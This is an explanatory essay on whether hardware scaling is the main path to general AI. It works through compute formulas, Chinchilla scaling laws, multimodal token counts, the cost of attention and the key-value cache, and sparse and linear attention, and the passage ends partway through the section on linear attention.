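# Do broader modalities, longer context and causal reasoning make scaling hardware the main path to general AI?

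## The argument and the terms it needs

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a capable human. Forecasts of when anyone will build one rely heavily on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Forecasters favor compute because it has grown steadily for a decade or more, so they can extrapolate it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) concedes that it is much harder to predict how compute turns into capability.

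One line of reasoning in this field makes hardware the main road to general AI. Set out as premises, it looks like this:

1. General AI needs broader modalities (kinds of input and output, such as images, sound, video and robot actions as well as text), longer context (more material for a model to draw on while it produces its next output) and causal reasoning (working out what would happen if someone changed something, as opposed to what tends to occur together).
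2. Each of these takes more compute.
3. More compute comes mainly from more hardware, meaning better chips and larger numbers of them.

Therefore scaling hardware is the main path to general AI.

People do reason this way, though seldom so neatly, and the clearest example is Alex Irpan, a researcher in robot learning. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, started from OpenAI's results with the transformer, the neural network design behind most current large models. OpenAI had built separate transformers for text, images and audio, and all of them worked fairly well. Irpan asked why people shouldn't train one model on all three at once. He saw no trade-off among the kinds of data "as long as you can scale large enough". He also favored betting on hardware over ideas, because the supply of ideas depends on the size of the research community, while consumers worldwide pay for faster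 hardware. He thought consumer demand was much the stronger force.

In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards general AI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. He changed the split to 65 per cent compute and 35 per cent algorithms in a 2020 post, and to 80 and 20 in a 2024 follow-up. Between the two posts, he moved the year by which he gave general AI a 10 per cent chance from 2035 to 2028, but kept his 50 per cent year at 2045. He explained that the wait will be short if scaling keeps working, but that if it stops working, the field will need ideas far from current methods, which take a long time to find.

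Irpan's argument was more tentative than the numbered premises. He called the percentages a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas. In 2020 he thought his scaling scenario was unlikely because many things had to go right, and he worried that learning without human labels might be far harder for images than for language. By 2024 he thought the scenario he had called unlikely had happened.

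Irpan defines general AI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95 per cent or more of economically valuable work, including physical work. This definition makes the need for broader modalities easy to defend, because a machine that stacks shelves has to see and move. The need is less obvious for cognitive work alone, and Irpan himself remarked that text is arguably enough to pass for a human.

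### Tokens, parameters and the cost of a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually pieces of words. Models that handle pictures often cut them into patches and treat each patch as a token. A parameter is one adjustable number inside the model. During training, software feeds the model tokens, measures how badly it predicted the next one, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model with its parameters fixed.

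Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs per token. Take a transformer in which every one of its $N$ parameters helps to process every token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so passing a token forward through the model costs about $2N$ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training needs a backward pass as well, to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again, or $4N$. For $D$ training tokens the total is

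$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with $10^{12}$ parameters on $10^{13}$ tokens therefore takes $6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the same model uses about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP for each token it processes. Once users have run $3 \times 10^{13}$ tokens through it, inference has used as much compute as training.

The approximation is good for what it covers. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Chinchilla, compared it with an operation-by-operation count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of no more than about 10 per cent. But Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute that grows with context, which was small for them because most of their models read 1,024 tokens at a time. The formula also describes only pretraining,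 the long first stage of next-token prediction. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages have begun to match or overtake pretraining in compute. Many of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model according to how well its attempts turn out.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. The Chinchilla paper's version is

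$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives the real next token on average, so lower is better. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. The researchers fitted the constants to their training runs and got $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

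For the trillion-parameter example, the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.034 and a data penalty of about 0.094. Suppose the developer gets ten times the compute, $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Using it all to train a model with ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.018, while using it all to train on ten times the tokens lowers the loss by about 0.045, roughly two and a half times as much. If the developer cannot get more than $10^{13}$ tokens, then according to the formula no increase in model size can lower the loss by more than 0.034.

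These numbers are a long extrapolation, since the fitted runs used models of at most 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula as a predictor and found it weak, and weaker as the gap in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs it was predicting. The direction of the example looks more reliable than its exact figures. Chinchilla's three fitting methods put the best number of training tokens for a trillion-parameter model at 21, 27 and 94 trillion. These estimates differ widely, but all are well above 10 trillion.

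Developers usually simplify all this to a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why a fixed ratio works. The ratio of tokens to parameters that minimises $L$ for a given $C$ grows as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close, that exponent is close to zero, so the best ratio changes little with compute. With the fitted values above, ten times the compute raises it by only about a quarter. However, the rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, developers often train a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule suggests because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

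### What "main path" could mean

The conclusion of the argument is ambiguous, and people who argue about it may well be defending different claims.

The claim could mean that hardware growth is *necessary* for general AI. To support this, someone would need to establish a lower bound on the compute general AI requires under any method researchers are likely to find, and show that existing chips cannot supply that much within a reasonable time. Such a bound is hard to establish because a better method could reduce the compute needed. Showing that hardware growth is necessary also wouldn't show that it is the main path, since electricity is necessary too and isn't considered the main path.

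It could mean that hardware is the *largest contributor* to progress, which is what Irpan's percentages describe. Testing this would require an agreed measure of progress and experiments that run old methods with new amounts of compute and new methods with old amounts. Irpan gave no unit for his split, but one option is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance). If hardware grows tenfold while efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and hardware accounts for about 68 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. This calculation works only if the threefold gain is the same at every scale. If a new method helps more in large training runs than in small ones, the credit can't be split cleanly between hardware and methods.

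Or it could mean that hardware is the *constraint whose relief would help most* now. The evidence for this would depend less on history than on estimates of how much progress the next billion dollars, or the next year of work, would bring if spent on chips, data or research. The answer can be very different from the historical one. In the example above, compute may have driven most of the progress before the developer ran out of tokens, but more data would now help more than more chips.

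Irpan's 2024 post contains the same split. He credits compute with 80 per cent of progress. He then assumes that general AI is near and looks for what might stop it. He supposes that hardware will keep growing, and calls data "the harder question". So in his account, hardware can be the largest contributor to progress without being the tightest constraint on it.

### Where the inference can fail

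The premise that each missing capability takes more compute is the weakest of the three, because a capability may need information that no amount of processing can extract from the available data. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients who took a drug recovered more often. If healthier patients were more likely to choose the drug, and the records contain nothing about their health beforehand, a larger model trained on the same records cannot separate the drug's effect from the effect of better prior health. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) states the general principle, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that observed associations are not enough to answer a question about the effect of an action. Answering it requires information about actions, or richer information.

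Mumuni and Mumuni accept something like the first premise but reject the conclusion. They define general AI as able to perform diverse cognitive tasks without additional training, and they include sensorimotor control among its requirements. They list four things that language models must acquire: embodiment (a body or its equivalent, through which to sense and act), grounding (a connection between symbols and the things they stand for), causality and memory. Broader modalities, causal reasoning and longer context all have a counterpart in that list. Yet they doubt that larger models and more data will be enough, because specialised fields have little data and neural networks tend to learn correlations. They call for "fundamentally new paradigms" that join neural networks to explicit, structured knowledge.

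This objection bears on whether scaling is sufficient, but leaves open whether hardware growth is necessary. Part of their case against current models rests on critiques from 2021 and 2023, and models have changed a great deal since. Their alternative also has a drawback, since they describe structural causal models, the most capable of the causal tools they compare, as extremely difficult to scale.

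Proponents of scaling can reply that compute can sometimes generate the missing information. A program that plays a game against itself produces its own experience, and Irpan expects something similar to work for language models and perhaps for robots. He acknowledges, though, that self-play succeeded in game-like settings with a clear score, easy resets and a simulator faster than real time, and that elsewhere it "sputtered and died".

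Even when a capability needs computation, the amount depends on the method. In the standard example, DeepMind first trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, then used the same training compute for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and four times as much data. The score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0 to 67.6 per cent. Some of the gain may come from smaller changes, including a better optimiser, but none of it took extra training compute. In a more dramatic case from Irpan's 2024 post, a model with under 2 billion parameters, trained on examples of instructions and good responses, outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about search, which Richard Sutton names in "The Bitter Lesson" as one of the two methods that benefit most from computation. They write that brute-force search with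 more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

The remaining step is from compute to chips. A developer who needs ten times the effective compute can buy ten times the hardware, find a method that needs a tenth of the operations, or combine the two. Irpan points out that ten separate improvements of 1.26 times multiply to a factor of ten, and that extra processors don't help if the code leaves them idle. Genewein and colleagues calculate effective compute by multiplying three factors: compute per dollar, dollars spent and algorithmic efficiency. A defender of hardware can answer that researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, which need chips. If so, some apparent algorithmic progress should be credited to hardware, and how much is an empirical question.

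## What images, sound and video add to the computation

The formula $C \approx 6ND$ applies to any token, whether it represents part of a word or part of a picture. The compute a new modality adds therefore depends mostly on how many tokens engineers convert its raw signal into, and they can vary that number widely.

### From a raw signal to FLOP

Take a color picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in research. It holds three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Software cuts it into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down, which makes 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A matrix multiplication converts each patch into a vector of the length the transformer uses for word pieces, and from then on the transformer processes the patch like any other token. A model with $10^{12}$ parameters therefore spends about $196 \times 2 \times 10^{12} \approx 4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP on reading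 the picture, and three times as much on training on it. (This leaves out attention, whose cost grows with the length of the input.)

An hour of video sampled at one frame a second has 3,600 frames, which at 196 tokens each come to about 706,000 tokens. For sound, the count depends on whether the model gets a transcript or the audio itself. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words in an average hour, which is fewer than 3,000 tokens. An hour of unbroken talk at 150 words a minute would be about 12,000 tokens. But a transcript loses tone, accent and every noise that isn't speech. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 tokens for each second of audio, or 144,000 an hour.

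Counted the same way as the video example, everything a child sees would be a small addition to a language model's training. Eighteen years with 16 waking hours a day is about $3.8 \times 10^8$ seconds, so one frame a second gives $7.4 \times 10^{10}$ visual tokens. Training a trillion-parameter model on them once would take about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, under 1 per cent of the $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that the same model needs for $10^{13}$ tokens of text. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

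The obvious objection is that one small frame a second is a poor substitute for sight. Nobody could catch a ball with it. Doubling the width and height of the picture quadruples the tokens, and the frame rate multiplies them directly:

| Visual input | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Tokens in 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 pixels, 196 tokens a frame, 1 frame a second | 196 | 706,000 | $7.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
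| 258 tokens a frame, 1 frame a second | 258 | 929,000 | $9.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 1,024 tokens a frame, 1 frame a second | 1,024 | 3.7 million | $3.9 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 224 × 224 pixels, 196 tokens a frame, 30 frames a second | 5,880 | 21 million | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 8K video for each of two eyes, 60 frames a second | 1.9 million | 6.7 billion | $7.0 \times 10^{14}$ |

The last row follows a calculation in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, a 2026 Substack essay that treats each eye as an 8K camera. This calculation makes the childhood total about 9,500 times as large, which is 70 times the $10^{13}$ text tokens in the example.

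Actual models are near the top of the table. According to the same essay, which draws on Google's documentation, Gemini by default samples video at one frame a second and uses 258 tokens for each frame, plus 32 tokens a second for audio. An hour of video with sound is then just over a million tokens. For still images, Gemini uses 258 tokens for a tile of 768 × 768 pixels, so one token covers about 2,300 pixels, compared with 256 for a 16 × 16 patch. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a tokenizer that produced 1,024 tokens per image, or one for every 64 pixels. The number of tokens per pixel can therefore vary 36-fold for the same picture. Coarser tokens lose detail, and a model that has to read small print needs finer ones. But consecutive frames at 60 a second are nearly identical, and the retina compresses and filters what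 it receives, as the essay acknowledges. The bottom row therefore shows what it takes to encode a scene naively, which may be far more than understanding the scene requires.

### Whether modalities get in each other's way

Processing image, sound or video tokens takes compute even when it doesn't harm a model's performance on text. If learning images also made the model worse at text, a developer would need more parameters or more data to recover the lost performance.

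Aghajanyan and colleagues carried out the first large study of this, with over 250 training runs on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules written as strings. Most of their models had between 8 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and they trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They fitted a Chinchilla formula to each kind of data alone, then described the loss on an equal mixture of two kinds, $i$ and $j$, as

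$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are the penalty for sharing a finite model and a finite amount of training, and they shrink as either grows. The modalities help each other if this penalty is smaller than $C_{ij}$ and compete if it is larger, in which case two separate models would do better on average.

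For speech and text, the fitted formula put the crossing point that needs the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Reaching it takes about $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute for the trillion-parameter run. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data than the formula called for, and it did cross over. If other pairs behave like speech and text, scale removed this obstacle some time ago, but that is far from certain because they tested only one pair at that size. Images, with or without captions, also gained less from scale than the other kinds of data. In their fits, a tenfold larger model removes 57 per cent of the size penalty for code but only 26 per cent for images.

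In a later study, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, models trained on images and text scaled much like text-only models. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch on captioned images, web pages that mix pictures with writing, and plain text. The models read images and text but wrote only text. Their loss fell as $C^{-0.049}$, almost exactly the $C^{-0.048}$ of the text-only GPT-3, so tenfold compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent in both cases. The best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at similar rates, as they do for text. When everything was trained from scratch, putting a separate vision network in front had no advantage over feeding image patches directly to the model.

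Models that also generate images scale differently from language-only models, at least under some training methods. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single transformer to predict words and to reconstruct images from noise. In their fits, the optimal amount of data grew with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.53}$ for language and $C^{0.63}$ for vision. The ratio of vision data to language data would therefore need to be 51 times higher for a model with 1 trillion parameters than for one with 1 billion. No single model size and data budget would suit both, so the developer would either undertrain vision or waste compute on language.

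A mixture-of-experts architecture narrows the gap. It passes each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, so the model can hold more parameters without using more compute per token. Tong and colleagues found exponents of 0.59 and 0.64 with this design. By the same arithmetic, the 51-fold imbalance falls to about tenfold, counting only the parameters active for each token.

Khandelwal and colleagues ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, and got a different result again: for vision, model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their models predicted discrete image tokens, and their vision loss included the words of captions. So the heavy need for data that Tong and colleagues observed in vision probably comes partly from how their models learned images.

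Khandelwal and colleagues did find interference between modalities. Adding 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens hurt text performance about as much as removing 51 billion of the text tokens would. Audio had almost no effect on the other two modalities, though vision hurt audio badly. When the researchers refitted the vision results by task, they found that text helped the models understand images but made them worse at generating them. Tong and colleagues found that adding captioned images hurt text performance, which they attribute to the captions' unusual writing style. Adding raw video caused no such loss on standard web text. Since Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned images, the two findings may well be compatible.

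Images and audio add substantially to the training computation but don't multiply it. Khandelwal and colleagues used their formula to plan an example training run of 15 trillion tokens for a developer who cares equally about text, images and audio. About a third of the tokens went to images and audio. Many of these were repeats, because the example assumed only a trillion distinct vision tokens and half a trillion distinct audio tokens. In their fits, however, endless passes over the same images were worth no more than two passes' worth of fresh images. Once repetition stops helping, a developer who is short of images needs new ones or a larger model. The formula's coefficients come from models of at most 8.3 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that another tokenizer could shift them.

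Some information can't be learned from more data of the wrong kind. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) tests this with a task in which a small network sees one digit, hears another, and has to give the last digit of their sum. Neither digit alone gives any information about the answer. Adding unpaired images or sounds never lowered the error, however many were used. Only pairs did, and only after about 2,900 distinct pairs and some 40,000 exposures to them. Below that threshold, performance stayed at chance. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the threshold itself won't carry over to larger models, but the need for pairs should, because silent videos in any quantity don't show which sounds go with which images.

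### Whether seeing improves reasoning about other things

Tong and colleagues call text a "lossy compression of reality" and hope that models trained on the visual world will learn the physics and causality that text leaves out. If they do, visual training might be worth its compute even for tasks that don't involve images.

So far the benefit looks real but narrow. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained models of 71 million to 3 billion parameters on 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about level, but the multimodal models did clearly better on mazes and maps described entirely in words. They also had more training in total, which could explain the gain, but general extra training should have improved the other benchmark scores too. A second study supports the idea that the gain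 comes from visual training. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with vision from a model's internal representations worsened its answers to spatial questions in text but not its answers to logic questions.

Elsewhere the gains are small or absent. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), adding image-generation data to a fixed amount of language training produced only minor fluctuations in language scores. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) found that training on images of document pages helps mainly with figures, equations, tables and complex layouts, which text extraction had mangled. *MathSight* (2025) found that pictures helped less as university mathematics problems got harder, and that strong models often did as well from the text alone. The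 best counter-example is a modest gain in *MathCanvas* (2025). A model trained on solutions that mix drawings with writing, but then prevented from drawing, still scored 1.0 point higher than a variant trained only on the written steps.

Visual training can also weaken a model's text abilities. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compared released vision-language models with the language models they came from and found double-digit losses on several text tasks. Further training on text alone did much less harm. The study traces the losses to a disruption in how the models distribute attention, and lists partial remedies such as freezing the language model or mixing text back into the training data. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on multimodal problems lowered scores on two text-only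 mathematics tests. Both cases involve adding vision to a model that had already learned language. Training on all modalities from the start mostly avoids the loss, which suggests that the training recipe causes it.

Training on text can also improve reasoning about images. *VOLD* (2025) used only text to train a vision-language model to reason, with a text-only model as its teacher, and the vision-language model improved on visual reasoning tests. Developers who want a model to reason better about images can therefore consider training it on text as well as on more images.

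### Learning from video

Some sceptics of near-term general AI argue that models can't learn from video the way they learn from text, and that more compute won't fix this unsolved research problem. Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch on unlabelled video, which makes their experiments a fair test of the claim.

In a navigation test, the model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command, and had to predict the next view. This is a simple form of world model, a learned internal model that predicts how a situation will change. To test planning, the researchers had it predict the outcomes of many eight-step routes, searched for one whose predicted final view looked most like the goal, and measured how far that route strayed from the correct path. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video planned better than one trained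 on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In a separate series of runs with 200 billion tokens each, performance leveled off once navigation data made up 1 per cent of the total. Adding general video also worked better than adding more specialised data for answering questions about images.

Models can learn usefully from video. The claim that they cannot has less support than the claim that method matters more than compute. Tong and colleagues changed their design one step at a time while keeping data, token counts and FLOP the same. They raised a score for matching pictures to detailed prompts from 0.45 to 0.65 by switching to a better image representation, a mixture of experts and a different prediction target. Text prediction also improved.

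The video results support only limited conclusions. The main experiments used a frozen image encoder that other researchers had trained with the help of language, so the model wasn't learning to see from video alone. Versions that worked from raw pixels generated worse images but answered questions about images almost as well, and the researchers think more compute could help these versions. Predicting a robot's next view also falls far short of learning physics or carpentry by watching. Other developers avoid predicting every visual detail. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, predicts an abstract representation of the video.

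### Whether general AI needs all these senses

Patel argues against the first premise by pointing to people born blind or deaf, who may lack skill with the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory input by adulthood, and concludes that these tokens can't be what makes humans smart. He adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer language tokens than the roughly 200 million he estimates for a hearing person.

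Blindness removes most of the tokens in any count like the one above, yet blind people can still reason, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence depends on the sheer volume of sensory data. It is weaker support for text-only models. A blind person still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf signer takes in language through the eyes. The examples show that people can do without any one of these senses, but not that they can do without all of them. They also concern human learners, who need far less data than current models.

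For cognitive work, images seem to add only a moderate amount of computation. A capable office worker reads charts, drawings and screens, so a system that replaces one needs some vision, or software that turns those things into text, but still images at reading resolution take fairly little computation. Irpan's definition of general AI also includes physical work, which demands much more, and *There Will Never Be Enough Compute* bases its case for hardware on this demand. The essay adds touch and balance to the two 8K cameras and estimates that one humanoid robot would need about 3 million tokens a second. At that rate, the world's current AI inference, which the essay puts at about 4 billion tokens a second using an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, would run only 1,300 robots.

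The best objection, which the essay itself raises, is that Tesla's cars drive through rush hour with eight cameras of roughly one megapixel each. The essay's answer is that driving with so little visual data took billions of miles of recorded driving to achieve, and works for one task on roads built to be easy to read. Household robots do seem to need better sensors. Figure, a robotics company, doubled the frame rate of its robot's cameras when it moved the robot into real kitchens, though that is a much smaller increase than moving to 8K video at 60 frames a second would be.

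Patel's own robotics example suggests that the shortage is in AI's ability to learn from a few hours of practice. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended jobs with one. The person uses the same motors and joints as the AI, so the robot's body is good enough for much of the work.

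The computation a working robot needs also depends on the size of the model that processes its sensor data. Processing three million tokens a second takes $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP each second with a trillion-parameter model, and a thousandth of that with a billion-parameter model. A robot could plausibly use the small model for balance and grip and run the large one only a few times a minute, in which case the 1,300-robot limit would be far too low.

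## What longer context costs, and cheaper ways to provide it

The figure of $2N$ FLOP per token leaves out attention. This omission hardly matters for short texts, but it matters much more for the inputs that general AI might have to handle. An hour of video is about a million tokens at Gemini's default settings. At Patel's estimate of fewer than 3,000 tokens of language an hour, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to fewer than 6 million. Most leading models now accept about a million tokens. In a ranking from November 2026 in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), nearly every model with a listed limit takes 1 million, and OpenAI's take 1.1 million.

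### What attention computes

Inside a transformer layer, each token is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. The layer multiplies this vector by weight matrices to get three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of that token's key with the new token's query. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses these to compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. A pronoun's vector can therefore include information from the name it refers to, even if the name appeared thousands of tokens earlier. Real models split the vectors into many heads that do this in parallel, but the total amount of arithmetic stays the same.

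For a token at position $n$, the scores take $n$ dot products of length $d$, or about $2nd$ FLOP. Adding up the values takes another $2nd$, so attention costs $4nd$ per layer. The weight matrices cost the same at every position. In the standard design, four matrices of size $d \times d$ produce the query, key, value and output, and two larger ones expand the vector to $4d$ numbers and shrink it again. Together they hold $12d^2$ parameters and cost $24d^2$ FLOP per token. The ratio is

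$$\frac{4nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{6d},$$

so the two costs are equal at $n = 6d$. For a model with $d = 8{,}192$ that is about 49,000 tokens. At one million tokens, attention costs the last token about 20 times as much as everything else.

Earlier tokens have fewer tokens before them, so the average over the whole input is half that. Reading a million tokens therefore takes about 11 times as much compute as the weights alone would. With 80 layers, this model has about 64 billion parameters and needs $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to read the million tokens. *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, a set of slides by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy (2026), gives the peak speed of Google's TPU v7 accelerator as $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP a second. At that speed, one chip would need at least ten minutes. Two million tokens would take four times the attention compute, because the total grows with the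 square of the length.

Doubling the model's width $d$ moves the crossing point to 98,000 tokens, so at a given context length, attention takes a smaller share of the compute in a wider model.

Developers also don't need this extra compute throughout training, because they usually train on short passages and lengthen them near the end. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report lists 119,000 GPU hours for extending the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, about 4 per cent of the 2.79 million used in training. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can take far more, because the model has to generate long sequences. Long context also adds more compute when people use the model than it does in pretraining, because each use requires it again.

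### Memory runs short before arithmetic does

A model that writes one token at a time would waste a great deal of work if it recomputed every earlier key and value at each step. The software therefore stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Suppose the example model has 8 key-value heads of width 128 and stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token then takes

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

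or about 0.33 MB, where the leading 2 counts one key and one value.

| Context in tokens | Attention cost of the last token, relative to the weights | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.16 | 2.6 GB |
| 49,000 | 1 | 16 GB |
| 128,000 | 2.6 | 42 GB |
| 1 million | 20 | 330 GB |
| 6 million (a working year of language) | 122 | 2 TB |

A TPU v7 has 192 GB of memory. The cache for one conversation of a million tokens would fill the memory of 1.7 chips, and the model's weights, at 2 bytes each, take another 129 GB. For a single user, caching the language from a working year of 2,000 hours would take about ten chips. If the model also kept video of those hours, at 258 tokens a second, the cache would take more than 3,000 chips.

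Longer context also slows generation, because the chips must read the entire cache to write each new token. A TPU v7's memory can supply 7,370 GB a second, so reading 330 GB takes about 44 milliseconds of one chip's bandwidth, while the arithmetic for that token takes about 1.2 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units would therefore sit idle most of the time. When serving many users at once, the chip can read the model's weights once for everybody, but it must read each user's cache separately.

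Faster arithmetic would do little for this model at this context length. Hennessy says that between the TPU v2 and the v7, peak arithmetic speed rose 50-fold while memory capacity and bandwidth rose only about 12-fold, and he expects the gap between memory and logic to widen. He also cites figures from 2016 in which one access to off-chip memory uses more than a thousand times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. More memory hardware can still relieve the shortage, but its supply is also limited.

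Model design has already made the cache much smaller. The example model has 64 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. If each query head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large. DeepSeek-V3 goes further by compressing each token's keys and values into one short vector per layer. According to DeepSeek's engineers, its cache takes about 70 KB per token, which makes 70 GB for a million tokens. That fits on one accelerator with memory left over, though the weights have to be stored elsewhere.

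### FlashAttention

A straightforward program for attention computes the score of every token against every other, writes this table to the accelerator's main memory, and reads it back to apply softmax. For a million tokens, the table for a single head has a trillion entries. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing this table by processing keys and values in blocks. It loads each block into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and computes the scores there. Softmax needs the sum over all the scores, so the program keeps a running total and corrects it as each block arrives.

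The result matches that of ordinary attention up to rounding, so the speedup does not reduce accuracy. In one of Dao's measurements on a GPT-2 model, memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The program recomputes some scores instead of storing them, so the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, and a comparison based only on FLOP would have made the faster program look worse.

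FlashAttention does not change the quadratic growth in arithmetic or the size of the key-value cache. Better programs of this kind may also bring little further gain. NVIDIA ran an automated coding agent for seven days, during which the agent explored more than 500 directions. Its best attention programs beat FlashAttention-4, a recent version, by at most 10.5 per cent and NVIDIA's own library by at most 3.5 per cent.

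### Sparse attention

Most earlier tokens are irrelevant to predicting the next one. Sparse attention saves computation by skipping them, but it is hard to tell which ones to skip without first computing attention over all of them.

In 2025, DeepSeek published two ways to reduce the computation that long context requires. *Native Sparse Attention* groups earlier tokens into blocks, compares the query with a compressed version of each block, and applies full attention only to the best-matching blocks and the most recent tokens. DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model this way from the start. With 64,000 tokens of context, the forward pass of attention ran 9 times as fast as full attention. The model scored slightly higher than a matching model with full attention, both on average across general benchmarks (0.456 against 0.443) and on LongBench, a set of long-document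 tasks (0.469 against 0.437).

DeepSeek's experimental V3.2 model selects individual tokens. A small component called the lightning indexer, which needs little compute, scores every earlier token, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In the example model, attention to 2,048 tokens takes about 4 per cent as much compute as the weights, whatever the length of the context. Because the indexer scores every earlier token, total compute still grows with the square of the length, but from a much lower base. DeepSeek more than halved its prices when it released the model.

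Accuracy changed little. V3.2-Exp scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the same as its predecessor. It lost 0.8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 2.5 on a mathematics contest, and gained on competitive programming. DeepSeek attributes the losses to shorter reasoning, and reports that they disappeared in intermediate versions that produced as much text as the older model. These are the developer's own tests, and most use short questions, so they are a weak test of whether the indexer misses something in a long document. This kind of sparse attention also still stores every token, because any of them might be among the next 2,048 the indexer selects. It therefore reduces how much memory is read far more than how much is needed.

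### Why a fixed-size state cannot recall everything

To stop the memory from growing at all, a model has to give up storing tokens separately. Linear attention does this by dropping softmax. The layer's output for a query $q$ is then $\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$, and the same sum can be written as a matrix times $q$. The layer therefore needs only the matrix, which it updates at each token:

$$S_n = S_{n-1} + v_n k_n^{\top}, \qquad \text{output} = S_n q_n.$$

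With heads of width 128, $S$ has 128 × 128 entries whether the model has processed ten tokens or ten million. If the example model used one such matrix per head, with 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, the matrices would take 168 MB in total, as much as the ordinary cache needs for 512 tokens.

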